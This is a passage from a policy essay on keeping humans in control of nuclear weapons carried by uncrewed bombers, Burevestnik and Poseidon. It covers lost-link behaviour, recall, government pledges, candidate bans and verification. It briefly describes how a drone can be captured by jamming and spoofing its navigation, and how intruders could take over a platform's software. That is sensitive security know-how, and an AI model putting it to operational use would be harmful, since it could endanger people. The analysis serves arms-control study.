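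Airline figures are good evidence about landing but poor evidence about flying along a hostile border. Airliners fly between well-equipped airports with help from controllers. They do not usually fly near an enemy that is trying to deceive them, and their navigation errors are seldom mistaken for the start of a war.

Further testing could show that automatic landing is safe much more easily than it could show that navigation would work in a war. To show with 95% confidence that an automatic system has a serious accident in fewer than one flight in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 flights without one. That is a lot, but flights with ordinary cargo count, because what an aircraft carries makes little difference to how it lands. Peacetime flights are much weaker evidence about navigation in a war, because an enemy may save its best jamming until then.

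The two kinds of failure also differ greatly in the harm they do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country flies 1,000 nuclear-armed sorties a year and its pilots have a serious take-off or landing accident once in 100,000 flights. If automation halved that rate, it would prevent one accident every 200 years. Suppose automatic navigation also adds a one-in-a-million chance per flight that an aircraft strays and the other side takes it for an attack, which would happen about once every 1,000 years. Automating all three functions would then be a mistake if such an incident did more than five times as much harm as a runway crash. It very probably would, since even a small chance of nuclear war outweighs a contaminated airfield. A government could instead let software land the aircraft and keep people in charge of where it goes.

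## Nuclear weapons and platforms that travel with no one aboard

An uncrewed bomber could patrol for days while operators on the ground controlled its course and kept its weapons locked. No government has announced that it flies nuclear weapons this way. However, Russia is in the last stages of developing two nuclear weapons that travel for many hours after release, and it has not disclosed whether anyone can recall them.

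### Why a government might want an uncrewed patrol

The main attraction is endurance. Horowitz and colleagues put the longest B-2 missions at 40 hours, whereas uncrewed aircraft have already flown for 80. With refuelling they could stay up for several days, until the engines ran short of lubricant or something wore out. (The record for a refuelled aircraft is 64 days, which two men set in a small Cessna in 1958 and 1959, but they were probably in no state to judge a nuclear order by the end.)

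A state that always kept some bombers in the air would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an enemy couldn't destroy those aircraft on the runway. Longer flights would make this cheaper by reducing the number of aircraft needed. Suppose an air force wants 12 aircraft aloft at all times and each needs 40 hours on the ground between flights. It needs 24 aircraft if each flight lasts 40 hours, but only 18 if each lasts 80 (12 × 120 / 80).

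A government could also keep drones near an adversary for days as a warning and then bring them home, which it can't do with a missile. Horowitz and colleagues add that weaker nuclear states may see drones as a cheaper, longer-range substitute for bombers, though cheap drones would be easier to shoot down.

Sending a nuclear-armed drone as a warning might impress an adversary less than sending a crewed bomber. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. Trump had remarked that having someone aboard would have made a big difference. An adversary could reason the same way about a nuclear-armed drone, decide that shooting it down was fairly safe, and leave nuclear weapons in the wreckage.

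### What goes missing with the crew

On a crewed patrol, at least two people are always with the weapons. Missiles in silos usually have nobody beside them, but they are on home territory, protected by fences and guards. A drone carries its weapons over the ocean or along a border with no one aboard, and if it comes down there, whoever reaches it first can take them.

Horowitz and colleagues also point out that a person aboard could disable a faulty system or disconnect it by hand. Remote operators can only send a command, which the software may fail to carry out, and an intruder who has taken over the software may block it. Removing the radio links would close one way in, but an intruder could still plant malicious code through the maintenance equipment on the ground, and the operators could no longer recall the aircraft.

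The harm an intruder could do depends on how the designers connect the aircraft to the weapon. Normally the crew supplies the signal pattern that a modern US warhead needs. Without a crew, the pattern has to be sent by radio or stored in the aircraft's computer. Storing it aboard would let whoever controlled the computer use it, so operators should send it with each release command instead. An intruder who controlled only the autopilot could then steer the aircraft to a foreign airfield or towards a capital city, but could not release or detonate the bombs.

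Horowitz and colleagues describe "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party takes over one state's platform and uses it against another state, leading the two states to fight each other. Flying the platform towards a capital could be enough to start a war. They think such escalation is unlikely, though it is among the worst outcomes they list.

They also argue that a government with uncrewed nuclear platforms on patrol would in effect have delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to radio links and onboard software. That would be accurate for an aircraft that could attack by itself after losing contact, but it seems too strong for one whose weapons stay locked unless people send a fresh command. Even then the argument is partly right, because the drone could stray and another state might respond to it even if it had released nothing.

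### The drone that Iran captured

In December 2011 an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, came down in Iran. Iranian television soon showed it looking largely intact. Horowitz and colleagues describe the event as a crash. According to Popular Science, Iran probably captured the drone by jamming its communications and feeding it false coordinates. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that the drone lost its communications link, tried to return to its base and landed in Iran because false satellite signals made its computer calculate that it had reached the base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

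The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, but either is a reason for concern about arming a drone with nuclear weapons. If the drone malfunctioned, its safeguards failed without any enemy action. If the engineer was right, the Iranians exploited the safeguard that makes the drone head for home.

When Iran captured the RQ-170, which carried no weapons, it gained an aircraft to copy. A nuclear-armed drone would have given it a warhead as well. Coded locks would probably have stopped Iran from using the warhead quickly, but it would have had time to take the warhead apart, study the design and perhaps reuse the nuclear material.

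### When the link fails

A programmer has to decide before take-off what the aircraft does if its operators can't reach it.

| Lost-link behaviour | Compatible with a separate release command? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Yes | An enemy can send the whole patrol home by jamming, or supply a false "home" |
| Wait in a fixed area | Yes, until fuel runs low | The enemy may learn where the aircraft circles |
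| Continue the patrol with weapons locked | Yes | Nobody can correct the course or pull the aircraft back from a border |
| Continue to the target and attack | No | The aircraft carries out an attack that people may have cancelled |

The last row applies even if the aircraft received the authorising order before the link failed, because nobody has yet commanded the release of that bomb.

An aircraft that loses its link should probably wait for a while and then return. Suppose that each aircraft loses its link once in 100 flight hours, for five minutes on average. Twelve aircraft constantly aloft would have about 1,050 such failures a year. If they turned for home at once, they would abandon about 1,050 patrols. If they waited for 30 minutes first, only about 0.25% of the failures, or two to three a year, would last long enough to send them home (e^−6, if the lengths follow an exponential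 distribution). An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 450 kilometres in those 30 minutes, so it should circle in an area that people chose beforehand, well away from any border.

This works in peacetime, but in a war the link might fail because the enemy had destroyed the control station. Any behaviour that still required a human release command would then leave the state with surviving bombers that could not retaliate. A crewed bomber that already had its authorising order could carry on without the link, because its crew give the release command. The main attraction of the uncrewed patrol was supposed to be that it would survive a first strike, but a surviving drone can retaliate only if someone who can command it also survives.

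A government could reduce this risk by keeping several control stations far apart. Letting the drone attack when it receives no signal would be cheaper, and a government that feared a surprise attack would be under strong pressure to choose that option.

The conflict is worse for an uncrewed submarine armed with missiles. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submarine that stays deep is out of two-way contact nearly all the time. Crewed submarines cope because the people who check the order and release the missiles are aboard. An uncrewed one would have to come up and expose an antenna for every release command, and so lose some of the concealment that makes submarines useful.

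### Palomares and Thule

In the 1960s, the United States kept crewed nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, with about twelve B-52s aloft at most times. It ended the practice after two accidents abroad.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its tanker while refuelling over Palomares, on the south coast of Spain. Seven of the eleven people aboard the two aircraft died. One bomb landed nearly intact, and the conventional explosive in two others went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took 80 days to find and recover it.

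Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 that was circling above Thule Air Base in Greenland to keep watch on the early-warning radar there. The fire started after a crew member had stowed foam cushions by a heating vent. Six of the seven crew survived by bailing out. The aircraft crashed onto the sea ice, where the conventional explosive in its four bombs went off and spread plutonium. The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out that if the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, American commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, much as they would have in a Soviet attack.

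The accidents mostly count against keeping nuclear weapons constantly in the air, and removing the crew would make that practice more attractive again. Neither accident is a simple argument for or against crews. The Thule fire would not have started in an aircraft without a cabin, and eight people would have lived if nobody had been aboard. The crews could not save the weapons in either case.

### How many aircraft would a constant patrol lose?

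Twelve aircraft that are always aloft fly about 105,000 hours a year (12 × 8,760). If one is lost per 100,000 flight hours, the patrol loses about one aircraft a year, and the chance of at least one loss in any year is about 65%.

The rate of one per 100,000 hours is a round number, but the published record is close to it for bombers and worse for drones. According to Air Force safety figures, roughly one B-52 has been destroyed per 100,000 hours over the aircraft's service life. Bloomberg calculated from military data in 2012 that the Air Force's Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk drones together had 9.31 serious accidents per 100,000 hours, against 3.03 for the whole fleet. Five nuclear-armed B-52s crashed on airborne alert or related flights between 1961 and 1968. If an average of twelve were aloft over those seven years, the rate was about 0.7 per 100,000 hours.

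| Basis for the rate | Events per 100,000 hours | Events per year with twelve aloft |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne alert, 1961–68 (estimate) | 0.7 aircraft lost | 0.7 |
| B-52, whole service life | About 1 aircraft lost | About 1 |
| Whole US Air Force (2012) | 3.03 serious accidents | 3.2 |
| Three types of drone (2012) | 9.31 serious accidents | 9.8 |

The last two rows overstate the losses, since a serious accident could also be one in which the aircraft returned with expensive damage. All three drones have a single engine, and some were early designs that the Air Force hurried into service. A drone built for nuclear weapons would surely do better. But to lose fewer than one aircraft in a century, the patrol would need a loss rate below one in 10.5 million hours, about a hundredth of the B-52's.

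Longer flights would help a little by reducing the number of take-offs and landings. The patrol needs about 1,300 flights a year if each lasts 80 hours, compared with about 4,400 if each lasts 24 hours. But refuelling also carries a risk, since the Palomares accident began during one, and if the aircraft had to refuel every 12 hours, there would still be some 8,800 refuellings a year.

Bombs with the newer, less sensitive explosive would scatter plutonium less often. Still, a government should expect to lose nuclear weapons regularly, and some of the aircraft would crash in or near other countries. Patrolling only in a crisis would greatly reduce the risk. A two-week patrol by the same twelve aircraft would total about 4,000 flight hours, with roughly a 4% chance of a loss at the B-52's loss rate.

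### Why the B-21 is to keep its crew on nuclear missions

The US Air Force's B-21 bomber comes closest to testing American policy, because the Air Force planned for it to be able to fly without a crew. Hruby and Miller reported in 2021 that only non-nuclear missions would be autonomous and that humans would control every nuclear mission. The bomber has been flying with pilots aboard since November 2023, and the Air Force does not appear to have announced any change to the plan for nuclear missions.

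Officers have mostly given practical reasons for keeping crews. General James Kowalski, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told reporters that he had seen no good argument for an uncrewed bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he doubted simulation and artificial intelligence could yet give confidence that a half-billion-dollar aircraft "consistently comes back to a US base" and provides the necessary surety. He also said he was "not particularly vested either way", so better data might have changed his mind.

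The senior defence official who spoke to Popular Science did not expect drones to operate in contested airspace, where a nuclear bomber might have to fly. An enemy could make an unarmed drone useless by cutting its data link, and losing a nuclear bomber this way would be far worse than losing a surveillance aircraft. According to a 2013 Air Force planning document quoted by Horowitz and colleagues, new safeguards might make nuclear strike by uncrewed aircraft feasible, but the Air Force might not consider it even then.

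General Robin Rand, a later head of the same command, said in 2016, "I like the man in the loop", especially for a bomber that also carries nuclear weapons. But a remote operator who has to command each release is also in the loop, so the phrase doesn't explain why the person should be aboard. The better reasons concern custody and links, and they apply even if the remote operator has complete control of the release.

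The American position is a policy about how to use the aircraft, so a later administration could drop it without changing much of the aircraft's design. Other governments would also struggle to verify the policy, since they can't see from outside whether anyone is in a B-21's cockpit.

Russian officials have sounded more open to the idea. CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016) reports that the commander of Russia's long-range aviation, Anatoly Zhikharev, spoke in 2012 of a possible "pilotless" nuclear bomber. Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian general's estimate from the same year that one might enter service in the 2040s. Unnamed officials told Pravda in 2016 about a hypersonic bomber with an uncrewed version, but the report is unconfirmed.

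### Cruise missiles and Burevestnik

A cruise missile also flies with nobody aboard, but it does not return. An American air-launched cruise missile flies at roughly 900 kilometres an hour for up to about three hours, navigating to coordinates that people chose before release. This raises few new problems for the per-weapon rule, because the human decision comes before the flight, which is fairly short.

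Burevestnik is a Russian cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which in principle gives it almost unlimited range. In October 2025 Russia's chief of the General Staff reported that one had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. That flight would have averaged about 930 kilometres an hour, an ordinary speed for a subsonic missile. Focus's *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника"*, a Ukrainian report, adds that Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight.

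By 2019 Russia had tested the Burevestnik cruise missile at least 13 times, and US intelligence and Western analysts counted only two of those tests as partly successful, according to *Russia is likely preparing new test of 'Burevestnik' cruise missile*. In August 2019 an explosion during work on the missile killed five nuclear specialists and, by most accounts, two servicemen.

The Burevestnik missile is probably still some way from regular service. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* reports that after the October 2025 flight Putin told the chief of staff that "we need to determine the possible uses", even though Russia had first announced the weapon in 2018. In May 2026 Putin said the work was in its final stage. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported in August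 that both of Russia's aircraft for tracking missile tests had arrived on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, probably for a new flight. In late September 72news.ru's *Washington Examiner указал США на отсутствие аналогов ракете «Буревестник»* still described the tests as in preparation.

Hruby and Miller note that Russia announced Burevestnik as able to stay airborne for days and perhaps to loiter or change course. Russia hasn't disclosed how much of this the software would decide. If the missile can loiter, leaders could launch it, wait and then call off the strike. But it has no landing gear and carries a running reactor, so calling off the strike would mean crashing it somewhere. Even a successful recall would probably leave a nuclear warhead and a broken reactor on the ground or in the sea.

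### Two days to New York

Poseidon is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which Russia built to cross an ocean and strike a coast or a group of ships. Its speed is uncertain. ifeng's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026) gives 60 to 70 knots, while El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* says it could reach 100. Horowitz and colleagues calculated travel times to New York at 70 knots, and the other times below use the same distances. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the fighting stops 24 hours after launch on average and could stop at any moment.

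| Launched from | Distance in nautical miles | At 60 knots | At 70 knots | At 100 knots | Chance the fighting stops before arrival (70 knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 12.5 hours | 11 hours | 7.5 hours | 36% |
| Denmark Strait | 2,900 | 48 hours | 41 hours | 29 hours | 82% |
| Bear Island, in the Barents Sea | 4,000 | 67 hours | 57 hours | 40 hours | 91% |

For an intercontinental missile with a half-hour flight, the same assumption gives about 2%. A slow weapon therefore creates a problem that fast ones hardly have. Two governments could agree to stop a nuclear war, and New York could still be destroyed the next day. Horowitz and colleagues argue that if nobody can recall Poseidon, launching it would seriously limit Russia's ability to negotiate an end to the war, because a nuclear strike would already be on its way.

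If recall is possible, the slowness becomes an advantage, because leaders would have a day or two to find out that a warning was false, compared with minutes for a missile. But a recall message would be hard to deliver, because seawater weakens a radio signal by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz. At 82 hertz, about the lowest frequency any navy has used to reach submarines, that distance is 28 metres. At Poseidon's reported maximum depth of 1,000 metres, the signal would be more than a million billion times weaker than at the surface.

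The torpedo would therefore have to rise to listen, or trail an antenna near the surface. If it did so every six hours on a 41-hour trip, a recall message would be delayed three hours on average, and one sent after the last listening period would be useless. Sound could carry a simple code over long distances underwater, but the enemy might hear the code and try to copy it. Any recall system gives the enemy something to steal, as do devices that disable missiles after launch.

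A government that couldn't recall the torpedo might still tell the other side its course so they could try to intercept it. This would require a lot of trust from people who had just learned that a nuclear weapon was approaching their coast, and they might well fail to stop it.

The benefit to Russia looks small compared with this danger. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Poseidon can't reach inland command centres or missile silos, so it would add only slightly to Russia's ability to retaliate, even if missile defences improved. It might matter more against ships at sea, where Russian leaders could see it as a way to use one nuclear weapon without hitting a city.

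### How close Poseidon is to deployment

Russia had not put Poseidon on combat duty by late 2026, as far as public reports show. Putin claimed a successful test in October 2025, in which a submarine launched the torpedo and the torpedo's reactor ran for some time. RIA Novosti's *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026) quotes Putin as saying in July that Russia was moving towards finishing the work and putting Poseidon on duty.

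The submarine Khabarovsk, which can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes, first went to sea on 17 August 2026. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, describes it as the first of three and says it was originally due to join the navy in 2020. It was still in trials at the end of November, according to El Cronista. An older submarine, Belgorod, has carried the torpedo for tests.

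Russian experts quoted by ifeng expect the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030. Honrada's *Новая российская подводная лодка с ядерными торпедами будет искать бреши* cites an estimate of 30 torpedoes for four submarines, which would leave six spares if each boat carries six. Such dates deserve some scepticism because Moscow has postponed the weapon's entry into service several times, according to Portal Obronny's *2M39 Posejdon*.

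### What is known about its autonomy

Poseidon steers itself with nobody aboard. Nearly everything else said publicly about its autonomy is inference. Hruby and Miller don't know whether it follows a programmed route or can detect and avoid obstacles. They think it is probably semi-autonomous, with people setting the detonation point before launch, because there is little need to search for a precise target with a warhead that large. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it can select its own target.

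A weaker claim, suggested by one Russian writer, is that Poseidon might use AI to evade the forces hunting it. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disagrees and expects it to follow simple, fairly direct routes, because simple software is more reliable. Sutton's guess is more plausible, because the weapon may have to work once, after years in storage, with no chance of repair.

Several people have suggested that Poseidon could wait at sea. A Russian military expert told Izvestia, in an interview that ifeng relays, that it could sit motionless in the ocean and start when it receives a signal. William Alberque, a former arms control official for NATO and the United States, thinks it could in theory stay at sea for a long time, according to Gazzetta's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*. Horowitz and colleagues mention reports of a launcher on the seabed. Honrada reports an American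 naval writer's idea that Poseidon could become a semi-autonomous part of the Perimeter retaliation system. No public evidence shows that Russia has connected the two or plans to.

### When is a waiting weapon released?

When a weapon can wait at sea or in the air, it is unclear which human act counts as its release. Normally a delivery vehicle leaves its platform and heads straight for its target, so launch and release are the same event. Horowitz and colleagues note that if a weapon can loiter until it receives permission to strike, launching it need not mean an attack has begun.

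Suppose a submarine leaves a Poseidon nuclear torpedo on the seabed in March, and someone sends it the signal to strike in May. If leaving it there counted as the release, the human command would be two months old when the torpedo set off, and nobody would have to consider whether the attack still made sense. If only the signal counted, a government could place dozens of these torpedoes around the oceans in peacetime and truthfully say that it had released none of them.

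It makes more sense to define the release command as the last human act without which the weapon cannot attack. How this works out depends on what the weapon does when it hears nothing:

- If it stays where it is and cannot arm without a signal, the signal is the release command. Each torpedo then needs its own signal, because one broadcast that started all 30 would be a single command for 30 weapons.
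- If it attacks at a set time unless somebody stops it, the release command was the launch. People are only on the loop after that, and a broken link leads to an attack.
- If it attacks when its sensors detect explosions or when it loses contact, no person has commanded the release at all.

Leaving a nuclear weapon unattended should still require an order from the national leader and a separate human command for each weapon, even if the strike signal comes later. Once left, the weapon is outside anyone's physical control. It may be difficult to retrieve, and somebody else might retrieve it first. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from a depth of about five kilometres, so even a warhead on the seabed is not safe from a determined rival.

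A torpedo that needs a signal and one that is counting down look the same on sonar, so other governments would also have to guess which kind they had found. Hruby and Miller warn that adversaries who can't predict what a loitering weapon will do may assume the worst and escalate. A navy that found such a torpedo off its coast would probably try to destroy it before learning which kind it was.

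## What governments have promised, and where a rule could draw the line

Nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what weapons such as nuclear torpedoes may do by themselves, so a navy that found one waiting off its coast would have more to guess about. But most of these states have publicly promised some kind of human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven of the nine, all except Israel and North Korea. None of these statements requires a separate command for each weapon or a crew aboard each platform.

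### Deciding, informing and executing

Before a nuclear attack, people and machines inform the leader with warnings, intelligence and lists of options. The leader decides, and others execute the decision, a stage that includes releasing the weapons. The pledges differ mainly in which of these stages they cover.

France, Britain and the United States made the broadest pledge in July 2022, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Three months later, the US Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop for informing and executing presidential decisions to end a nuclear attack as well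 as to start one.

The Trump administration repeated the American pledge in its report to the 2026 review conference. The 2022 version covers "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, and the 2026 version omits the quoted words. The shorter wording could be stricter, because officials no longer decide which actions are critical, or looser, because one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. The drafters may also have meant only to shorten the sentence. The Pentagon does not plan a new posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, so the administration's report is the best evidence that the pledge survived the change of president.

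Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in November 2024, affirming the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, connects it to the fear that leaders might let a machine judge whether to start a nuclear war.

The difference would matter for an AI command system like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed. A government could argue that a human controlled the decision, because the president approved the responses beforehand, but it could hardly claim to have a human in the loop for carrying out that decision.

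Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 has a different gap, because its statement of policy does not cover how AI informs the president. According to U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is US policy that AI "should not compromise" the integrity of nuclear safeguards, whether by affecting how weapons systems function or how crews check that an order is genuine, or by weakening the principle that people must act to execute the president's decision. AI's role in informing the president comes up only in a separate passage giving the opinion of Congress, which welcomes AI in early warning and planning and asks for particular care.

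Encode, a campaign group that helped develop section 1638, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that final authorisation stays firmly under human control. That may have been the intention, but "should not compromise" is weak wording for a law, and the section contains no ban, penalty or limit on spending.

Russia's report to the 2026 conference describes current practice and makes no explicit promise about the future. In the translation in *Messages from Moscow* (2026), Russia "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" and calls this approach "an absolute constant". *Messages from Moscow* describes the statement as encouraging because Russia does not seem to have made one like it before. But the wording would probably allow Perimeter, because Russia could still call human involvement decisive if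 a few officers in a bunker could launch every surviving missile.

France's *Доклад, представленный Францией в контексте действий 5, 20 и 21 Заключительного документа* (2025), the Russian translation of its report to the NPT conference, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president alone. The president also controls the operational status of the nuclear forces. According to the Arms Control Association, the report also refers to the joint pledge of 2022.

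| Text | What people are to control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, July 2022 | Informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Political pledge |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Informing and executing decisions to start and end nuclear use | Policy, which a president can change |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
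| Section 1638, December 2024 | Mainly execution | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Policy |
| French report, 2025 | The decision, plus the 2022 pledge | Account of doctrine |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| Russian report, 2026 | A "decisive" but unspecified part | Account of practice |
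| US report, May 2026 | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | Political pledge |

China's sentence is hard to classify because it doesn't mention nuclear weapons or make clear whether they count as "relevant". India's could cover decisions to move weapons or put them on alert, as well as decisions to use them, but it doesn't cover how people carry out those decisions. Britain separately promised in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its weapons at all times. Political control means control by elected leaders, and a government could claim to have it even if software released every missile after the prime minister's order.

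### What the promises leave out

No government has bound itself by treaty to keep a human in command of each nuclear weapon release. Noah Greene, then of CNAS, warned in 2023 that governments' commitments to do so depend on time and circumstance. The United States currently sees little need for autonomous nuclear weapons, partly because it does not see its rivals building them, and it could change its mind if they did.

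The promise about informing decisions is probably the hardest to keep. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. They help to analyse vast streams of data. An officer who reads a summary of that data is involved in informing the president, but can't know what the software left out. Kimball also cites Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, who warned that merging many sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in it. None of the pledges specifies how much of the underlying evidence a person has to see.

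Two of the texts come close to addressing platform functions. In their 2022 paper, France, Britain and the United States also promise to keep their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. Section 1638 mentions how weapons systems function. A critic could cite either text against a nuclear-armed drone that might fly to the wrong country. But a government could reply that the weapons stay locked throughout the flight, and neither text would settle the argument.

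Attempts to combine the separate statements into a common one have gone badly. In autumn 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a Mexican resolution on AI and nuclear decisions despite opposition from Russia and the other nuclear-weapon states, according to *Messages from Moscow*. These governments had mostly endorsed human control already, so they probably objected to other countries writing the terms.

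At the 2026 NPT conference, the last draft of the final document weakened earlier references to human control and to the risks of AI, according to ICAN France (2026), the French branch of a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. The conference did not adopt even this version. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president gave up on consensus on 22 May, after disputes involving Iran, the United States and a few others.

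### The candidate rules

Hruby and Miller's proposed ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems could allow some semi-autonomy as people come to understand the technology better. The ban's scope depends on what "fully autonomous" means. They first define autonomous weapons by their ability to identify, select and attack a target without meaningful human control. They then describe full autonomy as including the ability to change course, avoid obstacles or interceptors, identify a target, loiter, and return home without human help. If any one of these abilities were enough, the ban would cover a drone that flies home after losing its link, although that is one of the safer things it could do. They probably mean the combination, since they also say that no nuclear weapon system is fully autonomous today and some cruise missiles already change course to follow the ground.

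Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, two nuclear policy experts whom Hruby and Miller cite, suggest banning or limiting fully autonomous nuclear-armed systems that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Their proposal is narrower than Hruby and Miller's ban because it would allow fully autonomous systems that people could recall. A ban on all delivery vehicles that can't be recalled or redirected, autonomous or not, would be far more radical because it would outlaw all of today's ballistic missiles.

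A third rule would require a crew aboard every nuclear platform that moves, so that people stay with the weapons until release. It would have to exempt silos, which have nobody inside but are fixed in place.

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which four members of the US Congress from both parties introduced in April 2023, would have banned federal spending on using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, without meaningful human control (Common Dreams, *Bipartisan US Bill Aims to Prevent AI From Launching Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A spending ban would have been much stronger than section 1638, because officials can't lawfully pay for a programme that Congress has forbidden them to fund.

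Greene wants the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to lead negotiations on a stricter ban, which would cover research and development and include semi-autonomous nuclear weapons. He gives the example of a system that fires by itself after a human has locked in the target, which is the earlier case of the forty missiles. Greene's ban would clearly forbid such a system, and the American bill probably would too, since it treats launching separately from choosing targets. Hruby and Miller's proposal would not. But "semi-autonomous" is a risky word for a treaty, because the Pentagon's definition covers a missile that only steers itself to coordinates people chose. A ban using that definition would outlaw most existing nuclear missiles, which Greene surely doesn't intend.

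The table applies the rules to an uncrewed bomber whose weapons stay locked until people send a fresh command, to an ordinary air-launched cruise missile, and to Poseidon, assuming people set its target before launch. It applies the American bill as if other countries had passed it too.

| Rule | Uncrewed bomber | Cruise missile | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No full autonomy (Hruby and Miller) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
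| No full autonomy without recall (Cox and Williams) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recall test for every delivery vehicle | Allowed, but its missiles might not be | Banned | Banned, unless Russia can recall it |
| Crew aboard every moving platform | Banned | Allowed from a crewed bomber | Allowed from a crewed submarine |
| US bill of 2023 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Separate human command for each weapon | Allowed | Allowed, if the crew commands each one | Allowed, if each torpedo has its own command |

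The crew rule and the broad recall test give opposite answers for the bomber and Poseidon. The crew rule forbids the bomber, even though it can return with its weapons locked, but permits Poseidon, a torpedo that may travel for two days with nobody able to stop it, so long as the submarine that launched it had a crew. The recall test does the reverse. They conflict because the crew rule protects custody of the weapon before release, while the recall test preserves the ability to call off the attack afterwards. A government that wants both protections would need both rules, or another way to distinguish Poseidon from ordinary missiles.

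The three bans that depend on autonomy in targeting permit all three systems, and a government could sign any of them without giving up a weapon it has or is known to be developing. This isn't necessarily a fault, because such bans are meant to stop something worse that nobody has built yet.

### A limit on travel time

A rule could separate Poseidon from ordinary missiles by time in transit. If the fighting stops 24 hours after launch on average, as assumed earlier, the chance that it stops while the weapon is still on its way is about 2% for an intercontinental missile, 12% for a cruise missile that flies for three hours, 46% for a 15-hour Burevestnik flight and 82% for a 41-hour Poseidon voyage. A ban on nuclear delivery vehicles that can travel for more than, say, eight hours would probably cover both new Russian weapons, Burevestnik and Poseidon, but no ordinary missiles.

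The limit would have to apply to what the weapon can do, because a Poseidon launched 400 nautical miles from its target would arrive in under six hours at 70 knots. Time spent waiting on the seabed or circling in the air would have to count too. Governments could make an exception for weapons that people can recall, but outsiders could partly check a limit without exceptions. Norway's military intelligence, for example, confirmed Burevestnik's long flight without seeing its software.

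The difficulty is that Russia would give up two weapons and the United States none. Russia would want something in return, perhaps limits on American missile defences, which Putin has long given as the reason for building these weapons.

### Why software is hard to inspect

States can count silos and bombers by satellite. While New START was in force, the United States and Russia could also each make 18 inspections a year to check the other's declared numbers. Hiding a missile from these checks takes months of work, but a state could show inspectors software that waits for a human command and then replace it in minutes once they had left.

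To rule this out, inspectors would have to read the program, confirm that the weapon was running it, and repeat both steps after every update. Few governments would agree to that, because anyone who can read the program can look for ways to attack it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons.

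In the 2022 paper, France, Britain and the United States also declare that they do not target their nuclear weapons at any other state's territory. But crews can load wartime targets within minutes, and no other government could see them do it. The declaration may reduce the harm from an accidental launch, but it would not prevent a deliberate one. A government could also reverse a promise to keep a human in the loop without others seeing, though the change might take longer to program and test.

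Hruby and Miller think a ban on full autonomy would probably be easier to verify than a rule based on recall. They have a point about simple weapons. A missile with no sensor that can look for targets can't choose between them, and inspectors could check for a sensor without reading any code. The advantage mostly disappears for an aircraft full of radars and cameras, because no number of test flights can prove that software will never pick its own target. A state could demonstrate recall by launching an unarmed missile and calling it back in front of observers. But the demonstration wouldn't show that the link would work in a war, and the owner would want to keep the recall signal secret.

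The crew rule is easier to check for aircraft built as drones. Arms control has long dealt with aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons but are not supposed to. The United States altered its B-1 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russian inspectors could examine the changes. Inspectors could check in the same way that large drones are unable to carry nuclear weapons. This would not work for the B-21, which is meant to carry them and may be able to fly with or without a crew.

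### Substitutes for verification

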